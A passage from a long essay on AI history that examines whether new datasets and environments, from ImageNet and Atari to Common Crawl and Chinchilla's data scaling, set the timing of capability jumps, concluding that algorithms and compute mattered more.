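On both Caltech datasets, the new network scored far below the older methods without pretraining on ImageNet but beat them with it. On PASCAL it beat them either way, but about two thirds of its lead came from the pretraining. The PASCAL benchmark had not changed, and detection scores on it had barely improved for several years before R-CNN, so this result is the strongest evidence in this period that a dataset can cause a jump.

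Later work somewhat weakens the case for ImageNet's importance to object detection. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) reported that a detector starting from random weights could match one first trained on ImageNet if it trained for longer and used newer methods for keeping the calculations stable. The experiments used COCO, a detection dataset with more than 100,000 training pictures, much larger than PASCAL. On a dataset of that size, then, part of ImageNet's benefit was a head start that more computing could replace.

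The experiments show that the 2012 jump needed both ImageNet and the network. Old methods on ImageNet were stuck at about 26% error, and new networks on the old data often did worse than the methods they were meant to replace. ImageNet came first, in 2009. Cireşan's networks were running on graphics cards by early 2011, and Hinton's group published dropout in the summer of 2012, a few months before the contest. If ImageNet had appeared three years later, the jump would probably have been later too, but if it had appeared in 2006, it is hard to see who would have had the software to use it. If the trigger is the input that set the date, the network training method, including the code that made it fast enough, is a better candidate than ImageNet.

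The contest more plausibly explains how quickly the field adopted deep networks. Cireşan's wins in 2011 had not changed what most vision researchers did. In 2013, 24 teams entered the ImageNet contest, more than in the previous three years together, and most of them used deep convolutional networks. *Academic competitions* describes the contest as the catalyst and test bed for the new methods, not their source. Researchers in other fields also built datasets modeled on ImageNet. *Where have we been?* (Fei-Fei and Deng, 2017) lists SpaceNet, ShapeNet, MusicNet and a medical ImageNet, among others.

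### Tiny Images and CIFAR-10

80 Million Tiny Images came out a year before ImageNet and was larger, but its labels were unchecked, and no jump followed it. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman collected the pictures automatically by sending tens of thousands of nouns to search engines, and stored them at 32 by 32 pixels. Deng and colleagues estimated that only 10 to 25% of the pictures under a given label were correct. Simple lookup methods still did reasonably well on the dataset, but it was a poor test because correct answers could be marked wrong.

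Tiny Images had its main effect indirectly, through subsets with checked labels. In 2008 Hinton and two students, Krizhevsky and Vinod Nair, used a summer school of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) to make one. Students there spent part of their time checking labels with a program that Krizhevsky and Fergus had written. This work produced CIFAR-10, with 6,000 pictures in each of ten categories, and a companion set with 100 categories.

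Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2025), in *How small is big enough?*, argue that CIFAR-10 did more for deep learning than its size suggests. Before 2009, researchers had mostly used handwritten digits, which were too easy, or Caltech-101, which had only about 50 pictures in most categories. CIFAR-10 was big enough to train a network and small enough that, as Fergus told them, "every student can run CIFAR-10 on their laptop". Researchers could test an idea on it with little computing power and take the idea to ImageNet if it worked. Krizhevsky did this with AlexNet. One of its techniques, a simpler formula for the output of each unit, made a test network learn CIFAR-10 about six times as fast. A speed-up of that kind mattered for AlexNet because its full training run on ImageNet took most of a week.

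The evidence for this argument is seven interviews, a survey of 295 researchers and an analysis of 28,393 papers from 2010 to 2022. Papers that used CIFAR-10 received more early citations from other papers, and more citations from patents, than similar papers that used other labelled datasets. Citations measure attention, though, and a popular dataset attracts papers for many reasons. Five of the seven people interviewed had links to CIFAR, as does one of the paper's authors. The interviews are still more convincing than the citation counts, because they describe how people used the images. They also suggest that a dataset can contribute to a jump that appears on another dataset. The 2012 jump appeared on ImageNet, but CIFAR-10 let a small group with little money make its mistakes before the expensive training run.

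### Three hundred million pictures

After 2012, networks got much deeper and chips much faster, but most researchers kept training on the same 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Chen Sun and colleagues at Google and Carnegie Mellon tested the effect of more data using JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million images in about 18,000 categories. Software had assigned the labels from web signals, and about 20% of them were wrong.

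In 2017, Google researchers trained a 101-layer ResNet on JFT-300M, a dataset of 300 million images, using 50 graphics processors for about two months, and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. Its top guess was correct 79.2% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet alone. Pretraining on the larger dataset also raised the detection score on COCO from 34.3 to 37.4. Detection accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added a similar amount, as Banko and Brill had found with text in 2001.

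A gain of 1.7 percentage points on ImageNet is modest for a 250-fold increase in training images. "Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era" (2017) says the gain could have been larger, since the network was trained without a search for the best settings and went through the images only about four times. Bigger networks gained more from the extra images than smaller ones, which suggests that network size was partly limiting the gain. Few researchers outside Google could try to improve on the result, because Google did not release the dataset.

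## Games and simulators, 1997–2021

Games are a cleaner test than photographs of whether a new dataset or environment determines when capability jumps, because the rules stay the same while the programs improve. A program can also generate its own practice games, as many as its developers can pay for. If the arrival of an environment determined the timing, playing strength should have jumped soon after researchers first connected their programs to each game.

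### Deep Blue and the grandmaster games

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. Like earlier chess programs, it searched sequences of moves and replies, scored the positions at the end of each, and chose the move that held up best against strong replies. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a machine with 480 chips built only to search chess positions, which averaged 126 million positions a second during the match. In three minutes it could examine every line of play about six moves deep for each side, and it followed the more forcing lines further.

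Deep Thought, the Deep Blue team's earlier machine, searched about 700,000 positions a second when it beat a grandmaster in 1988. Nine years later, Deep Blue was roughly 180 times as fast. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls wanting from the beginning to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, an older chess computer, ran a thousand times faster.

Deep Blue also had a database of 700,000 grandmaster games, which Wissner-Gross treats as the dataset behind the win. In the opening, the program used it to give a move a bonus of up to half a pawn if strong players had chosen that move often, recently and with good results. When one move stood far above the rest, Deep Blue could play it without searching, as it did for eight moves in a row in the second game of the 1997 match.

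IBM's team had used the database since 1991, including in the version of Deep Blue that lost 4–2 to Kasparov in February 1996, so it doesn't explain why the win came in 1997. Between the two matches, the team increased the number of chips from 216 to 480 and rebuilt the formula that scores positions, increasing the number of chess patterns it used from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. Campbell and colleagues credit no single factor, and a one-point margin over six games is too small to separate their effects. But the main changes between the two matches were faster hardware and more hand-written chess knowledge.

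### Atari games and Q-learning

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced an interface that lets learning programs play games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console with more than 500 games. It is built on Stella, a free program that has imitated the console on ordinary computers since 1996. The interface passes the screen image to the learning program, accepts one of 18 joystick actions and reports any change in the score as the reward. Games run at up to 100 times the console's speed.

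The first results were modest. Bellemare and colleagues tuned the standard learning methods on five games and tested them on 50 others. The methods beat simple strategies, such as repeating one action or pressing buttons at random, on 40 of the 55 games. Programs that saved the game and simulated different sequences of actions from that point did much better, but took about 15 seconds to choose each action.

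The jump came in December 2013, when Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented the deep Q-network, or DQN, from the London company DeepMind. Its learning rule, Q-learning, was about twenty years old. For each action in each situation, the rule keeps an estimate called Q, which is the number of points the player can expect from then on if it takes that action and plays well afterwards. Later points count for a little less. After every action the program moves its estimate toward a target:

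> target for Q = points just earned + 0.9 × the highest Q in the next situation

The 0.9 is the discount on later points, and designers can choose a different value. In a corridor of three squares where the only point comes from stepping off the far end, all the estimates start at zero. The program wanders until it steps off the end, and the estimate for that step rises to 1. The next time it moves from the middle square to the last one, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1, so the estimate for that move becomes 0.9. Later the estimate for the move from the first square becomes 0.81. The value spreads backward from the reward, and a program that always picks the move with the highest estimate now walks straight to the end.

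A table of estimates does not work for Atari, because almost every screen is new. DQN replaces the table with a convolutional network, which takes in the last four screens as small grey images and estimates Q for every joystick action. Earlier combinations of Q-learning and neural networks were sometimes unstable. Consecutive screens are nearly identical, and the program's own behavior determines what it sees next, so the network can overreact to recent experience. DQN therefore stores its last million frames and trains on random samples from them, a technique from 1993 called experience replay. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance fell severely when DeepMind switched off replay in later tests.

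Mnih and colleagues used the same network design and settings for seven games, and trained a separate copy on 10 million frames of each. These are the average scores:

| Game | Random play | Best earlier learner | DQN | Expert human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
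| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

Compared with people, DQN did worst on games that require long-term planning. By 2015 DeepMind had extended the tests to 49 games. DQN beat earlier learning methods on 43 of them and scored above 75% of a professional tester's level on more than half.

The jump can't be measured in years of earlier progress, because all the earlier scores on the Atari interface came from the preceding year and a half. Its cause is also hard to isolate. The interface appeared in July 2012 and AlexNet won its contest that autumn, so DQN came 17 months after the interface and about 14 months after AlexNet. DQN also used AlexNet's code for graphics cards, which required square inputs, so Mnih and colleagues cropped the screens to squares. The Stella emulator had been available for 16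 years, so a capable laboratory could have written its own interface. Training a deep network on raw screens was harder, and is the more likely trigger.

Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a simple method with no deep network could play at a level competitive with DQN. The method copied some of the assumptions built into DQN's network, such as attending to the distance between two objects rather than their positions on the screen. So some of DQN's gain came from a good description of the screen, which could be written without a graphics card. However, Liang and colleagues were able to learn from DQN when they wrote their description.

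The Arcade Learning Environment gave researchers a common test. Companies had designed its games to entertain people, so researchers couldn't shape them to suit an algorithm, and having dozens of games made it harder to succeed with tricks that worked on only one. Most reinforcement learning papers used it afterwards, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). However, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that research groups had come to run the test in many different ways, which made comparisons less consistent.

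### Go with and without human games

Go is thousands of years old, so the availability of the game can't explain why DeepMind's AlphaGo succeeded when it did. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. It combined deep networks with a 2006 method that searches the more promising lines of play more deeply. Its networks first learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions in recorded games, and then improved by playing against themselves.

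DeepMind removed the human game records from the next version of AlphaGo, which weakens the case that they were the trigger. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes this version, AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the winner. A search uses both to look ahead and usually finds a better move than the network would have picked by itself. The program plays games against itself using this search, then trains the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winner. A better network improves the search, which provides better moves to train on.

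After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. Silver and colleagues also trained the same network design on human games. That network started out stronger and was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught one was playing better within a day. Human records may have made the win over Lee come sooner, since AlphaGo Zero followed 19 months later, but they weren't essential once the algorithm improved. The 19 months probably understate the time that human records saved, because AlphaGo Zero's designers had already learned a great deal from AlphaGo.

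DeepMind (2017) presented the AlphaGo series as increasingly efficient. The version that beat Fan ran on 176 graphics cards, the one that beat Lee on 48 TPUs (Google's own chips for neural networks), and AlphaGo Zero on four TPUs. Those figures cover only the hardware for playing a match. AlphaGo Zero trained on games against itself instead of human records, and generating those games took many more machines. Each self-play move took about 0.4 seconds, so 4.9 million games of 150 moves would take one machine about 3,400 days. To finish in three days, DeepMind needed more than 1,100 machines at once.

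*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (December 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a general version of AlphaGo Zero that learned chess, shogi and Go from their rules. In chess, it used neither a database of grandmaster games nor hand-written patterns, and it searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 126 million.

### StarCraft II and Dota 2

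StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, with most of the map hidden. Programmers had been able to connect bots to the original StarCraft since 2009, but in 2017 amateurs could still beat the best ones. In August 2017 DeepMind and the game's maker, Blizzard, released an interface to StarCraft II and recordings of human games. In *StarCraft II* (2017), Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues tried standard reinforcement learning on the full game and made no significant progress. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) notes that one of their agents never beat the easiest built-in opponent.

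DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional player Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 in December 2018, 16 months after the release. This version could see every visible part of the map at once, without moving a camera as people must (DeepMind, *AlphaStar*, 2019). Komincz later beat a prototype that had to use the camera. By October 2019, a version with camera and speed limits closer to those of a human player ranked above 99.8% of players on the official European server.

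The final version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, first learned by imitating 971,000 recorded games, which alone put it above 84% of players. Then 12 agents trained for 44 days, with 32 TPUs each, in a league where some agents were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. The league kept the agents from cycling through strategies, learning to beat one while forgetting how to beat another.

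Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured what the human games were worth by training without them. They used a simplified setting with one map and one type of match, and rated the results on the Elo scale, on which a higher number means a stronger player:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no human games | 149 |
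| Built-in "very easy" opponent | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" opponent | 603 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning with full use of human games | 1,540 |

This is the strongest evidence among the games that data was a necessary input. With the same algorithm and training limit, the agent trained without the recordings was worse than the weakest built-in opponent. The 2017 release is still not a clear case of a trigger. DeepMind had helped build the interface in order to beat top players, so the short lag partly reflects a laboratory preparing its own next project. The league was also new, and training used 384 TPUs for 44 days, far more computing than most groups could get.

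OpenAI Five, by contrast, learned to play Dota 2 without imitating human games. Valve had published this five-a-side fantasy battle game in 2013. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the system, which beat the world champions 2–0 on April 13, 2019. It learned with PPO, a 2017 algorithm that adjusts a network in small steps toward actions that earned more than expected. The team attributes the result mainly to scale. Training took about 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10²² operations, over ten months. The network was 20 times as large as AlphaGo's and trained for 25 times as long.

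OpenAI Five could play only 17 of Dota 2's 117 characters, and hand-written rules decided which items to buy. In a public trial it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though opponents quit 3,140 of them. Excluding those games, it won about 99.0%.

| Game | Environment available | Jump | Main method | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Centuries ago; game database in use from 1991 | 1997 | Tree search, 1950s | 480 special chips |
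| Atari | Emulator 1996; shared interface 2012 | 2013 | Q-learning, 1992; replay, 1993 | Graphics-card training, 10 million frames per game |
| Go | Ancient | 2016 | Selective search, 2006; deep networks | 48 TPUs for the match |
| StarCraft II | 2017; original StarCraft 2009 | 2018–2019 | Imitation, then a new league method | 384 TPUs for 44 days |
| Dota 2 | 2013 | 2019 | PPO, 2017 | 6.7 × 10²² operations |

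The time from an environment's appearance to the jump in capability ranges from under a year and a half to thousands of years, so a game's release date would have been a poor guide to when a program would master it. The cost of computing is a better guide, at least for the last three rows, where only a few laboratories could have afforded it.

### When rewards are rare

The Atari release also included games that learning agents could not play well for years. Bellemare and colleagues singled out one of them, Montezuma's Revenge, as difficult in 2012. The player has to climb down ladders, swing from a rope and jump over a rolling skull to reach a key, which gives the first points. DQN scored zero on the game in 2015.

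The corridor example shows why. Until the program steps off the end for the first time, every target is 0 + 0.9 × 0, so it has nothing to learn from. DQN finds its first points by pressing buttons at random. With four choices at each step, getting five right in a row takes about a thousand attempts on average, and getting 20 right in a row takes about a trillion. Each extra step multiplies the number of attempts by four, so a faster computer helps very little.

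Researchers made progress on Montezuma's Revenge by finding new ways to explore it, while the game itself stayed the same. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, raised scores substantially by starting practice from points that human players had already reached. In 2018 OpenAI passed the average human score by rewarding its program for reaching screens it predicted poorly. *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across the standard set of 57 games to 2020, when a program used a separate controller to manage its learning in each game.

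The same problem explains much of the difference between Go and StarCraft II. Go gives a reward only once, at the end of the game, but a program that plays a copy of itself wins about half its games. An untrained program that plays StarCraft II against a built-in opponent loses every time, so it has nothing to learn from. Berner and colleagues avoided the problem in Dota 2 by also rewarding smaller things, such as collecting resources, and say these extra rewards were important.

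In 2019 a group led from Carnegie Mellon University published MineRL, a dataset of more than 60 million frames of recorded human play in Minecraft, a game of digging and building. The group also ran a contest in which programs had to find a diamond. Finding one takes a long chain of steps: collecting wood, making a table and a wooden pickaxe, mining stone and iron, and then digging deep. No entry succeeded, but the rules allowed only eight million frames of practice and four days on one machine, so the failure reflects those limits as much as the recordings.

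In 2022 OpenAI used much more data to train a network that could make diamond tools in Minecraft. It paid people to record about 2,000 hours of play along with their key presses, and trained a network to work out the key presses from the picture. That network then labelled 70,000 hours of online video, and a second network learned to imitate the players. After further training with rewards for each item along the way, the second network made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of its ten-minute attempts. The same reinforcement learning without the imitation stage earned almost no reward. As in Go, a better algorithm later removed the need for human data. Early in 2023 Danijar Hafner and colleagues collected diamonds without human recordings using DreamerV3, which learns to predict the game and practises inside its own predictions.

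In 2020, Facebook researchers released a learning interface for NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that builds new levels for every game. It runs very quickly, so agents can practice with little compute. In a contest the following year, hand-written bots still beat the trained agents, and neither came close to finishing the game. The score rises often enough for a program to learn from it, but a program can raise it by fighting weak monsters near the entrance without getting any closer to the end.

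### Gym, MuJoCo and what carried over

MuJoCo and OpenAI Gym gave researchers shared tools for reinforcement learning in general, as the Atari interface had for one console. MuJoCo, which Emanuel Todorov and colleagues presented in 2012, simulates the physics of jointed bodies pushing against the ground and other objects. Researchers used it to teach simulated figures to walk and run, and results improved greatly from about 2015. OpenAI Gym, released in April 2016, gave all environments the same two basic commands, one to start a new attempt and one to take an action and return the new observation, the reward and whether the attempt is over. Someone who had written an algorithm for Pong could try it on a simulated walker with few changes.

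Gym made experiments easy to repeat and algorithms easy to compare. It mostly repackaged existing games and simulators, so it can't have caused a jump by adding new experience. OpenAI tested PPO on simulated bodies in MuJoCo and on Atari games before using it for Dota 2.

Agents' skills hardly transferred to new settings. A DQN network trained on one Atari game could not play another well, and AlphaZero needed a separate training run for each board game. Even within Dota 2, the team had to alter OpenAI Five's network when the rules changed, and did so more than twenty times to avoid retraining from scratch. The algorithms and engineering transferred much better. OpenAI used OpenAI Five's training system to teach a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers. The hand practised in MuJoCo simulations that varied friction and the block's weight so that the real values would fall within the simulated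 range. PPO later became a standard way to adjust language models with human feedback.

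## Web text and language benchmarks, 2014–2023

Between 2016 and 2023, language models went from picking answers out of a Wikipedia paragraph to holding a conversation. New data accompanied almost every step. The releases were of two kinds, which histories of the period tend to conflate: benchmarks with their own training examples, and large collections of plain text, without questions, for a model to train on before it attempted any task.

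### Three reading benchmarks

Before 2016, most reading tests were either too small to train a neural network on or somewhat artificial. MCTest, for example, had 2,640 questions about short stories, while larger collections came from programs that blanked out words in news stories and children's books. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contained 107,785 questions that paid workers had written about 536 Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a stretch of text from the accompanying passage. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

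SQuAD has two scores. Exact match gives credit only if the program picks the same words a person did, while F1 gives partial credit for overlap. If the right answer is "property damage" and the program picks "severe property damage", exact match is zero, but F1 is 0.8, because the program found both right words and added one wrong one.

When SQuAD was released, the Stanford team's own program, which used hand-designed features, reached an F1 of 51%. Four months later, a neural network had reached 70%. Researchers can't have invented much in that time, so the gain probably came from having enough questions to train networks they already knew how to build. SQuAD was therefore arguably a trigger, but only for programs that find answers in a given paragraph.

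GLUE and SuperGLUE measured gains in capability rather than triggering them. Each combines existing datasets and averages a model's scores on several tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) required every task to have existing public training data. They credited the rapid gains on GLUE to larger models, more computing power, more text and better network designs.

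| Benchmark | Released | Human score | Machine score | Months to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (exact match) | June 2016 | 82.3 | 82.4 (Alibaba) and 82.7 (Microsoft), January 2018 | 19 |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | 88.4, by early July 2019 | about 14 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | 90.2 (Google), January 2021 | 20 |

### Why the human scores misled

Fortune covered the SQuAD result under the headline *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), but Alibaba's system had outscored people only on exact match. Its F1 was 88.6%, against 90.5% for people by the Stanford team's method. *NewsQA* (2016), using a different method, reports a human F1 of only 80.7% on SQuAD. Machines were within three points of that lower figure five months after SQuAD's release, but were still below the higher one after nineteen months.

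The human answers also came from people in a hurry. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found that SQuAD's workers earned $9 an hour at a recommended pace of five questions in two minutes, and that workers on one SuperGLUE task earned $3.60 an hour. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only a small sample of the questions, while machines answered all of them. *Human vs. Muppet* (2019) likewise based GLUE's human score on at most 500 test examples per task. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues also found wrong answers in some answer keys. For example, one passage says shower gel is a good substitute for shampoo, but the key marks "true" for the question of whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel.

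A person who reads the shower gel passage will usually lose that point, but a program may gain it by learning accidental patterns in how the question writers worked. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (Storks, Gao and Chai, 2019) describes tests of whether a second sentence follows from a first, on which programs beat simple guessing without seeing the first sentence. It also reports that crowd workers scored 73.5% on a set of English exams from Chinese schools, while experts scored 94.5%, so the human baseline can differ by 21 percentage points depending only on who takes the test.

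Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested how brittle the SQuAD programs were. They added a distracting sentence to each passage without changing the right answer or misleading people. The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75% to 36%. When they added ungrammatical strings of words instead, four models averaged 7%.

Google passed the SuperGLUE human score on January 5, 2021, and Microsoft overtook Google a day later, according to Endicott in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*. Microsoft's announcement said its model was "by no means reaching the human-level intelligence" in understanding language. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that a system can exceed the average human score without outperforming people on every task. By early 2023, ChatGPT was far more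 useful than any of the specialised systems, but Declerck and colleagues report that it scored lower than both those systems and the human baselines on the SuperGLUE tasks in their comparison. It scored 58% on choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event, compared with 100% for humans.

If a benchmark's training examples had driven progress on it, larger benchmarks should have seen larger gains. Storks and colleagues ran a linear regression on a set of language-inference benchmarks, using results as of October 2019, and found no statistically significant relationship between a benchmark's size and either the best accuracy on it or the improvement since its release. By eye there was a slight upward trend, and benchmarks with fewer than 1,000 examples had improved little. A benchmark's age didn't significantly predict how close machines were to people either. This is weak evidence,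 since the tasks differ in difficulty and bAbI, an artificial test with simple sentences, reached 100% with relatively little data. But it fits the idea that by 2019 most of what the models knew came from outside the benchmarks' training examples.

### Plain text and the first GPT models

The jump in language capability came from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in ordinary text. The text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. Engineers can then adjust the model for a particular task, as vision researchers did with networks first trained on ImageNet.

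OpenAI's first GPT model, released in June 2018, had 117 million parameters and was pretrained on BookCorpus, a set of about 7,000 self-published books that researchers in Toronto and at MIT had collected in 2015. At that scale, pretraining on the books mattered more than using a transformer. In a small experiment by OpenAI, the model's average score on the test tasks fell by 14.8 points without pretraining, and by 5.6 points when it was pretrained but used an older network design instead of the transformer.

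BookCorpus was easy to replace, however. ELMo, an earlier pretrained model, used a 2014 news corpus, and Google's BERT added Wikipedia to the books a few months after GPT. BookCorpus had also been available for three years before GPT, and pretraining was the idea that made it useful.

| Model | Main text | Text first available | Lag | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (June 2018) | BookCorpus, about 7,000 books | 2015 | 3 years | 117 million |
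| GPT-2 (February 2019) | WebText, 8 million web pages | OpenAI built it for the model | none | 1.5 billion |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Filtered Common Crawl | 2011 | about 9 years | 175 billion |

OpenAI built WebText from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, using Reddit's readers as free quality control. The company kept the dataset private, but two outsiders published an imitation, OpenWebText, before the end of 2019. Since the pages were already online and the dataset was easy to copy, the lack of it is unlikely to have held back the whole field.

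### What Common Crawl was waiting for

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that copies billions of web pages and gives them away. Its founder, Gil Elbaz, left Google in 2007, worried that the company's data would give it a monopoly on innovation. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), the organisation never set out to supply AI developers, and for most of its history its users were mainly researchers from various fields. Its first crawls date from 2008, but the public had no real access to the data until October 2011, according to *Financing Common Crawl*.

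Language researchers had been working with hundreds of billions of tokens for years before GPT-3. Google Research's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* (2006) offered six DVDs of word-sequence counts from about a trillion tokens. Pennington, Socher and Manning's *GloVe* (2014) turned words into lists of numbers that capture their meanings. Stanford offered a version trained on 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl, compared with the 300 billion tokens later used to train GPT-3.

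*N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl* (Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen, 2014) is the closest thing to an experiment on what the text could do by itself. It used 975 billion English tokens from the 2012 and 2013 crawls to build a language model of the kind that speech recognisers used, which estimates each word from the four words before it. The model stored more than 500 billion distinct sequences, almost three times the number of weights in GPT-3. Adding models of this kind to translation systems raised their BLEU scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points out of 100, a useful gain but not a jump.

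Counting word sequences could not get much more out of the text. Such a model learns nothing about "kitten" from sentences about "cat", and it predicts each word from at most the four words before it. In "The trophy would not fit in the brown suitcase because it was too big", the word "trophy" is too far back to help the model predict "big".

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, removed both limits. For each word, the network calculates how relevant every other word in view is, then combines their information in those proportions. A transformer can connect "it" with "trophy" however far apart they are. Earlier neural networks could do this to some extent, but they had to process words one after another. A transformer processes all the words in a training passage at once, so engineers can spread the work over many chips. Baack thinks the transformer created the new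 demand for Common Crawl.

The transformer arrived three years before GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes how models grew over those years from 100 million parameters to 17 billion, before GPT-3 reached 175 billion. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, nearly five times as many as OpenAI Five had used to master Dota 2 a year earlier. OpenAI had reason to expect a larger model to perform better. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues there had published scaling laws showing that a model's prediction error falls smoothly and predictably as its size, training text and compute grow.

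The way OpenAI trained GPT-3 suggests that compute was scarcer than text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes how OpenAI filtered 41 monthly web crawls, or 45 terabytes of compressed text, down to 570 gigabytes, about 400 billion tokens. The filtered crawls made up more than 80% of the text OpenAI had gathered but only 60% of the text used in training, which drew more often on books, Wikipedia and an expanded version of WebText. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so about 180 billion came from the crawls, less than half of what OpenAI had filtered.

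GPT-3 made a large advance on tasks it had never been specifically trained for. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, GPT-2 had scored 55. GPT-3 scored 81.5 from an instruction alone and 85.0 with a few worked examples in its prompt. Brown and colleagues found that for most tasks the gains grew smoothly with model size, so the jump is much smaller when progress is measured against spending rather than time. Common Crawl had long been available. The transformer made it usable, and the jump came when someone was willing to pay for the computing.

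At the end of 2020, the volunteer group EleutherAI brought much of this within reach of other groups by publishing the Pile, an 800-gigabyte mixture of books, code, scientific papers and filtered web pages. *The Pile* (2021) reports that models trained on it did significantly better than models trained on raw or filtered Common Crawl, so the mixture mattered as well as the amount. Frontier developers also used the Pile, though for them it was a convenience. According to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), Microsoft and Nvidia trained their 530-billion-parameter model on eleven parts of the Pile along with Common Crawl. The model went through the Wikipedia portion 3.2 times and one web collection 3.6 times, a sign that carefully chosen text was running short even though web text was plentiful.

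### How much text a model needs

The 2020 scaling laws had advised developers to spend most of any extra computing on larger models. In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that this advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that the two should grow in step, at about 20 tokens per parameter. A standard approximation makes it possible to work out what that means for a given budget:

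> compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training GPT-3 took roughly 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.15 × 10²³ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute is 120 times the square of the parameter count. The same compute would therefore have been better used to train a model less than a third of the size, with about 51 billion parameters, on more than three times the text, a trillion tokens. At that ratio, a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on 3.5 trillion tokens.

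DeepMind tested the rule with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about as much compute as the company's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Both models used essentially the same collection of text. The improvement came from a better estimate of how to divide compute between model size and training text, so it was an algorithmic advance in the use of data. The result also made the supply of text a practical concern, because developers now had a reason to train on several times more of it.

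Filtering further reduces the supply of training text. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) puts RefinedWeb, a cleaned version of everything in Common Crawl up to June 2023, at about 5 trillion tokens. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), one heavily filtered collection keeps only about 1% of the crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens. A model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion tokens under DeepMind's rule of 20 per parameter. Many developers now exceed that ratio because a smaller model trained on more tokens is cheaper to run.

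They also tested whether filtering helps. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. They then trained models of many sizes repeatedly on each version. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, most of the filtered versions continued to give better results than the unfiltered text. From 330 million parameters up, the unfiltered text eventually gave better results. Large models even improved when given extra documents whose words the researchers had put in random order. By their extrapolation, training on the whole 240-trillion-token crawl may start to give better results than training on RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ operations, about three million times GPT-3's training compute. This is a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, and filtering is still worthwhile at compute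 levels like GPT-3's. But it suggests that the amount of useful data in Common Crawl depends on how much compute the developer has.

### LAION and Stable Diffusion

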